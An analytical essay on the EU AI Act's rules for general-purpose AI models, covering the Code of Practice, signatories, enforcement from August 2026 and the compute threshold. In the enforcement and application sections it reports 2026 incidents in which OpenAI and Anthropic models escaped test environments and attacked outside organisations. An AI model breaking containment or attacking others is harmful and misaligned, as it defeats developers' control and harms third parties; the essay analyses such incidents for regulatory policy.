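A provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies with the Act until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Signing a code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Act does not include the presidency's November wording, which would have accepted self-regulatory instruments as a way to show compliance.

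The codes also carry less legal weight than the presidency had planned. Its text gave companies that followed an approved code a presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator would have started by assuming they complied. The final Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, but Genna extends it to codes and treats a breach of a code as equivalent to a breach of the Act. Article 101 does not support treating the two breaches as equivalent, because the Commission must find one of the listed violations, and breaking a code is not among them. A company that keeps its commitments can expect the Commission to take this into account when it sets a fine. If the company abandons them, it loses its evidence of compliance.

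Parliament also did not get the drafting process it had asked for. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up the codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". But the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which limited the industry's influence and gave providers a reason to cooperate.

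The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. The version amended in 2026 no longer includes this power.

The joint paper probably helped to bring codes into the Act. Neither Parliament's Article 28b nor the Council's earlier position relied on them, and codes entered the negotiations in the Commission's text a day after the paper appeared. But Google had already asked in October for a code of practice for the most advanced models, and the Commission had known since the talks broke down on 10 November that it needed something to offer the three governments. The paper may therefore have strengthened an existing idea.

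### What each side obtained

France, Germany and Italy lost on the defining points of their proposal. The Act regulates models directly, divides them into tiers and backs its rules with fines. They fared better on substance, because most developers have few duties beyond disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements in the Act, most of them duties to provide information. For models below the threshold, they found only one that requires more than that, the copyright policy. The Act is even less open than the joint paper in one respect, because model cards are normally public, while the documentation under Article 53 goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. GPAI providers have to publish only the summary of training data.

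Parliament secured binding duties and a central regulator, but gave up much of Article 28b. Providers below the threshold do not have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data for bias or run a quality management system under the GPAI chapter. Bommasani and colleagues also criticised the lack of access for independent auditors and the lack of a channel for users and others to report harm.

The outcome partly matches The Future Society's blueprint. The Act separates models from systems, uses compute as a provisional measure and reserves the heaviest duties for the most capable models. However, it has two tiers of models and covers generative systems under separate transparency rules, whereas the blueprint placed all three groups on one scale. Its compute threshold is also ten times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the organisation recommended in its December memo.

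These similarities are not evidence that The Future Society caused the result. The Spanish presidency was working with tiers and compute in October 2023, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits another organisation, which it calls the Center for AI Governance, with the proposal to select models by compute.

The Future Society accepted the compromise. On 30 January 2024, three days before the ambassadors voted, its *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged the member states and Parliament to pass the law. The organisation called the transparency requirements "reasonable" and welcomed the testing and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk. It warned that, without the Act, citizens would wait at least two more years for protection. It also wrote that European industry groups and others "overwhelmingly" favoured the Act, a claim that glossed over the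 campaign several technology associations had waged against the foundation-model rules two months earlier.

The statement did not repeat the December memo's call for a lower threshold and stricter duties. Some governments were considering whether to reopen the deal, and pressing for either change could have put the binding rules at risk.

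## Where the two sides part, and what has happened since

The Commission published the Code of Practice for GPAI models on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it supports took effect. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. Any provider can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to show that it meets Article 53. The chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

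### Who signed the Code, and what refusal costs

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but also Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had pressed for lighter rules in 2023. The Commission's list has since changed and now has 21 full signatories.

Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company had signed. The chapter xAI accepted supports the Act's strictest duties, so it was the rules on transparency and copyright that xAI objected to.

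Providers face no fine for not signing the Code, but those that don't sign must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

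### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk

Drafting the code reopened part of the 2023 dispute. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those with systemic-risk models. It had no performance indicators, which would have let outsiders measure whether a company was meeting its commitments. It also made assessing some risks optional, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

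Several of the Act's negotiators objected. Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had represented Parliament and the Spanish presidency, signed a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories insisted that assessing systemic risks was mandatory and asked her to reject any code that did not reflect this.

The final safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other systemic risks themselves, and they set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Critics object that companies are still defining systemic risk. Although developers know their models best and regulators have no agreed scale of risk to impose, a company racing to release a model has a reason to set lax criteria.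 A regulator that checks only whether the company met its own criteria would not detect that they were too lax.

The Future Society raised a related concern in November 2026, in an open letter to EU leaders with two other organisations, CeSIA and Pour Demain. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much compute a company has used and how its models performed in evaluations.

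### Enforcement since August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the AI Office relied mainly on technical talks with providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. On 2 August it gained formal powers to demand documents, have a model evaluated, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, order a model off the market. That week, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

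The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported more than thirty recipients in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). It also described a separate set of questions on copyright, aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

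Two incidents soon dominated this work. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

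Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed afterwards (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Act's scientific panel contributed questions. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked on The Future Society's 2023 blueprint, but panel members serve in a personal capacity.

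Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The two most prominent cases were therefore still at the first stage four months after the Commission's powers took effect.

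The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept the providers' duties in Articles 53 and 55 and did not delay their enforcement. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on models became enforceable first, although France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Act to concentrate on applications.

### Do developers keep commitments that carry no penalty?

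The three governments expected publicity and the prospect of later penalties to hold developers to a code, while their critics expected selective compliance.

Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023 without legal penalty. From that August, it had to obey the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under that law. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not X's departure from the code. But the episode illustrates how the final Act differs from the joint paper. Signatories of the GPAI Code can also leave at any time, but the Act's duties still apply to them.

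Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani offered broader evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed scheme based on the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

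These scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without describing how. The researchers also had no comparison group of companies under binding rules. Still, the joint paper relied on publicity to expose breaches, which cannot work where companies disclose nothing.

A newer test began in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and reviews by a board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but his administration announced no means of enforcing it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Stan (2026) recounts in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had refused the EU Code,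 reportedly drafted the text.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories set no date for the auditors to finish.

The Hugging Face breach is awkward for both sides. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier and that executives had pushed for faster testing. That is close to what the critics of self-regulation predicted. But OpenAI had signed the EU Code, and the Act's duties had applied for almost a year. Neither prevented the breach, though nobody could yet enforce the duties or impose fines.

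Several of the same companies now have enforceable duties in Europe but have made only unenforced promises in the United States. The case for penalties weakens if they undergo comparable audits in both places and publish comparable results. It strengthens if the American audits are late or kept secret while the European ones are not.

### Have binding rules held back European developers?

Cédric O warned that the Act could kill Mistral, while The Future Society expected compliance to cost frontier developers little. Mistral's valuation rose from about €2 billion in December 2023 to €11.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the GPAI duties took effect, when it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

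Mistral might have grown faster without the rules, so its growth does not prove that they were harmless. Arthur Mensch evidently still considered them a burden. In July 2025, the month Mistral committed to the Code, he joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years.

Capital appears to matter much more than compliance costs. Even if compliance cost ten times The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would be only 0.8 per cent of what Mistral raised in that round. OpenAI announced a round of $40 billion in March 2025, about twenty times as much as Mistral's. Compliance costs cannot explain a gap of that size, and the gap largely determines how much compute each company can buy.

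Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023, but it fell behind its competitors. Jonas Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that a European language model was not enough to sustain a business, and the company turned to software that helps governments and firms use AI. The GPAI duties were still eleven months away, and they would have been light because Aleph Alpha had no known model near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Competition with far richer developers is the more direct explanation for the change, though anticipation of the Act may have put off some investors.

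Neither history includes companies that were never founded or models that developers chose not to build. Developers' behavior near the threshold would be better evidence. If the upper tier is a serious burden, European developers that could afford larger training runs should stop just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, or exceed it only when they have customers outside the EU. If they exceed it as soon as they have the money, the burden is probably small.

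### Can regulators control risk at the application alone?

Mensch used his comparison with an engine to argue for regulating only how models are used, while the Centre for Future Generations used its comparison with a building to argue for regulating the models as well.

In the incidents of summer 2026, models attacked outside organisations while their developers were testing them. No customer had chosen a use for the models, and no other company had built a product with them. A law that covered only applications could have regulated only the developers at that point, and they had not yet offered an application.

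A defender of the three governments could reasonably reply that the failure lay in the surrounding system. The models ran as agents with tools and internet access, and without that access they could not have broken into anything. Ordinary law also applies to break-ins, just as Mensch said it applies to malware. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action in California that accuses it of violating a state law on computer access.

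This reply is right about containment, but it also makes the developer responsible for a model's safety before anyone uses it, which the joint paper had declined to make a legal duty. Lawsuits may give developers a reason to be careful, but they come after the damage and do not give a regulator earlier access to the model.

The Act may also have a gap here, because it exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers testing. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's plans argue the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission has not yet tested that view in a formal decision.

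A year before the breaches, The Future Society examined the Act's readiness for agents in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. They found that legislators had not written the Act with agents in mind, although many of its provisions apply to agents. In their scheme, the model's developer builds the basic safeguards, the company that makes an agent adapts them to its purpose, and the organisation that uses the agent follows the resulting rules. That division works for a finished product, but in a developer's own test, one company fills all three roles and nobody further along the chain can catch its mistakes.

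Incident reports could settle more of this dispute than comparisons with engines and buildings. For each serious incident, regulators would need to record which party could have prevented it with the information and access it had at the time. If deployers could have prevented nearly all of these incidents, rules on applications would be enough. The cases from 2026 are evidence against this, but they are few, and the high-risk rules that would provide the comparison do not yet apply.

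### Is training compute a sound dividing line?

The Future Society accepted compute as a temporary measure, while Google objected that it tracks capability only if training methods stay the same. They have not. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, the compute needed after *t* months is

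compute needed = original compute × 2^(−*t*/8).

A capability that required 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would require about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, about 23 times less. Any fixed threshold would become ten times too high in about 27 months. The estimate is based on models built up to 2023, so the later figures are extrapolated.

One example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. DeepSeek said this step cost about $294,000. On mathematics and coding tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest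 models available. The Future Society's recommended threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered both V3 and R1.

Compute used after the initial training creates a further difficulty. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's training compute, but not the compute the finished model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models such as o1 do better when they work on a problem for longer, so two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in what they can do.

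The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Another company could have trained V3 further, using as little compute as the step to R1 took, and stayed far below that threshold. The one-third rule protects small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is a poor measure of how much more capable a model has become.

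Despite these weaknesses, the threshold is still useful as a first filter because it is easy to apply, and the Commission can correct its omissions by designating models below it. But this relies heavily on companies reporting their compute accurately and on a small evaluation unit finding the dangerous models that the filter misses. The AI Office could test the filter by evaluating models above and below the threshold for the same dangerous abilities. If those below it often performed as well as those above, the Commission would have good reason to sort models by their test results instead.
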